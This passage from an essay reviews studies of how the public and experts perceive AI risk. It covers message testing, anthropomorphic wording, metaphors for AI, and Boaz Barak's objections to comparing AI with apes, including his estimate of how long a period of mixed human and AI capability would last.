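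Experts who knew less about AI safety were less worried. For example, 41 per cent of those unfamiliar with scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI more capable than themselves, thought AI could always be turned off, compared with 15 per cent of those familiar with it. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. The correlations are also weak. The strongest, between knowing about instrumental convergence and doubting that AI could always be turned off, was 0.30, which accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation.

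### Messages that lead to action

Changing someone's estimate of a risk is different from getting them to act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI, covering six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times, which makes the ranking far more precise than the one from AI Impacts.

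Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall. Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to relate to dangers nobody has experienced. They tested existential risk as a theme but didn't test the comparison with apes, which might make the danger less abstract because the animal is familiar. Still, their results suggest that an argument about losing work, like the one about Leontief's horses, would gain more support than one about orangutans.

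Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that campaigners use these everyday concerns to build demand for AI regulation in general. But people who want to protect jobs may be satisfied with retraining or a tax on automation, neither of which would make a superintelligence easier to control. For someone worried about loss of control, a popular message is useful only if it leads to policies that also address that risk.

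### Whether the metaphor changes the view

The comparison with apes also treats AI as a living creature, and critics of such language worry that it distorts people's judgement. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 815 Americans in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Most read articles about language models or recommendation systems, written either with or without descriptions of the systems in human terms. For instance, one version mentioned how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other mentioned only the mechanisms behind them. The wording had little or no effect on whether people feared losing control of AI, or on their other views.

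Another group of 97 read articles that openly warned of catastrophe, and their views did change substantially. So a single session can change people's minds about AI, but a warning seems to matter much more than a humanlike verb. If the orangutan analogy persuades anyone, it is probably because of what it claims will happen to us. Hou and colleagues caution that years of exposure to humanlike language could still have an effect that one session doesn't reveal.

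Cheng (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked people for their own metaphors for AI. The answers fell into 20 main types. These types, together with how warm, competent and humanlike the metaphors made AI seem, accounted for about 21 per cent of the variation in how much people trusted AI. This doesn't mean the metaphors caused the trust, because someone who already distrusts AI may call it a thief for that reason. Similarly, someone who already fears AI may like the comparison with apes.

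### Barak's objection

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has written about the future of AI with Aaronson, thinks such comparisons mislead people even when they persuade them. In *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them*, he argues, much as LeCun does, that intelligence and agency need not go together in a machine. He is responding to the idea that AI will be a new species. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees' brains, so on this view an AI three times "bigger" than us might treat us as we treat chimpanzees.

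He accepts that somebody will eventually build an AI that resembles an individual creature with its own goals, but he doubts that most powerful AI systems will be like that. This is a good objection to the claim that AI in general is a second species, but one creature-like system might be enough to cause a disaster. The outcome would then depend on whether people could use the other systems to contain it.

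Barak also expects a long period in which AI is better than people at some skills and worse at others. He supposes that the hardest skills need X orders of magnitude more computing power than the easiest, and that computing power doubles about every two years, following Moore's law. A tenfold increase then takes about seven years, so the period lasts about 7X years. If X is 3, people have roughly two decades to adjust. But companies can also buy more chips. If they increased the computing power behind their models fourfold every year, a tenfold increase would take only 20 months, and the two decades would shrink to five years.

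He objects equally to reassuring comparisons, including descriptions of language models as parrots, as blurry copies of the web, and as the latest in a line of information systems that includes markets and bureaucracies. He believes modern AI is "a fundamentally new concept", so he accepts a version of the difference-in-kind claim while rejecting the species comparison. He allows only that one aspect of AI, or one type of system used in a particular way, is like something else.
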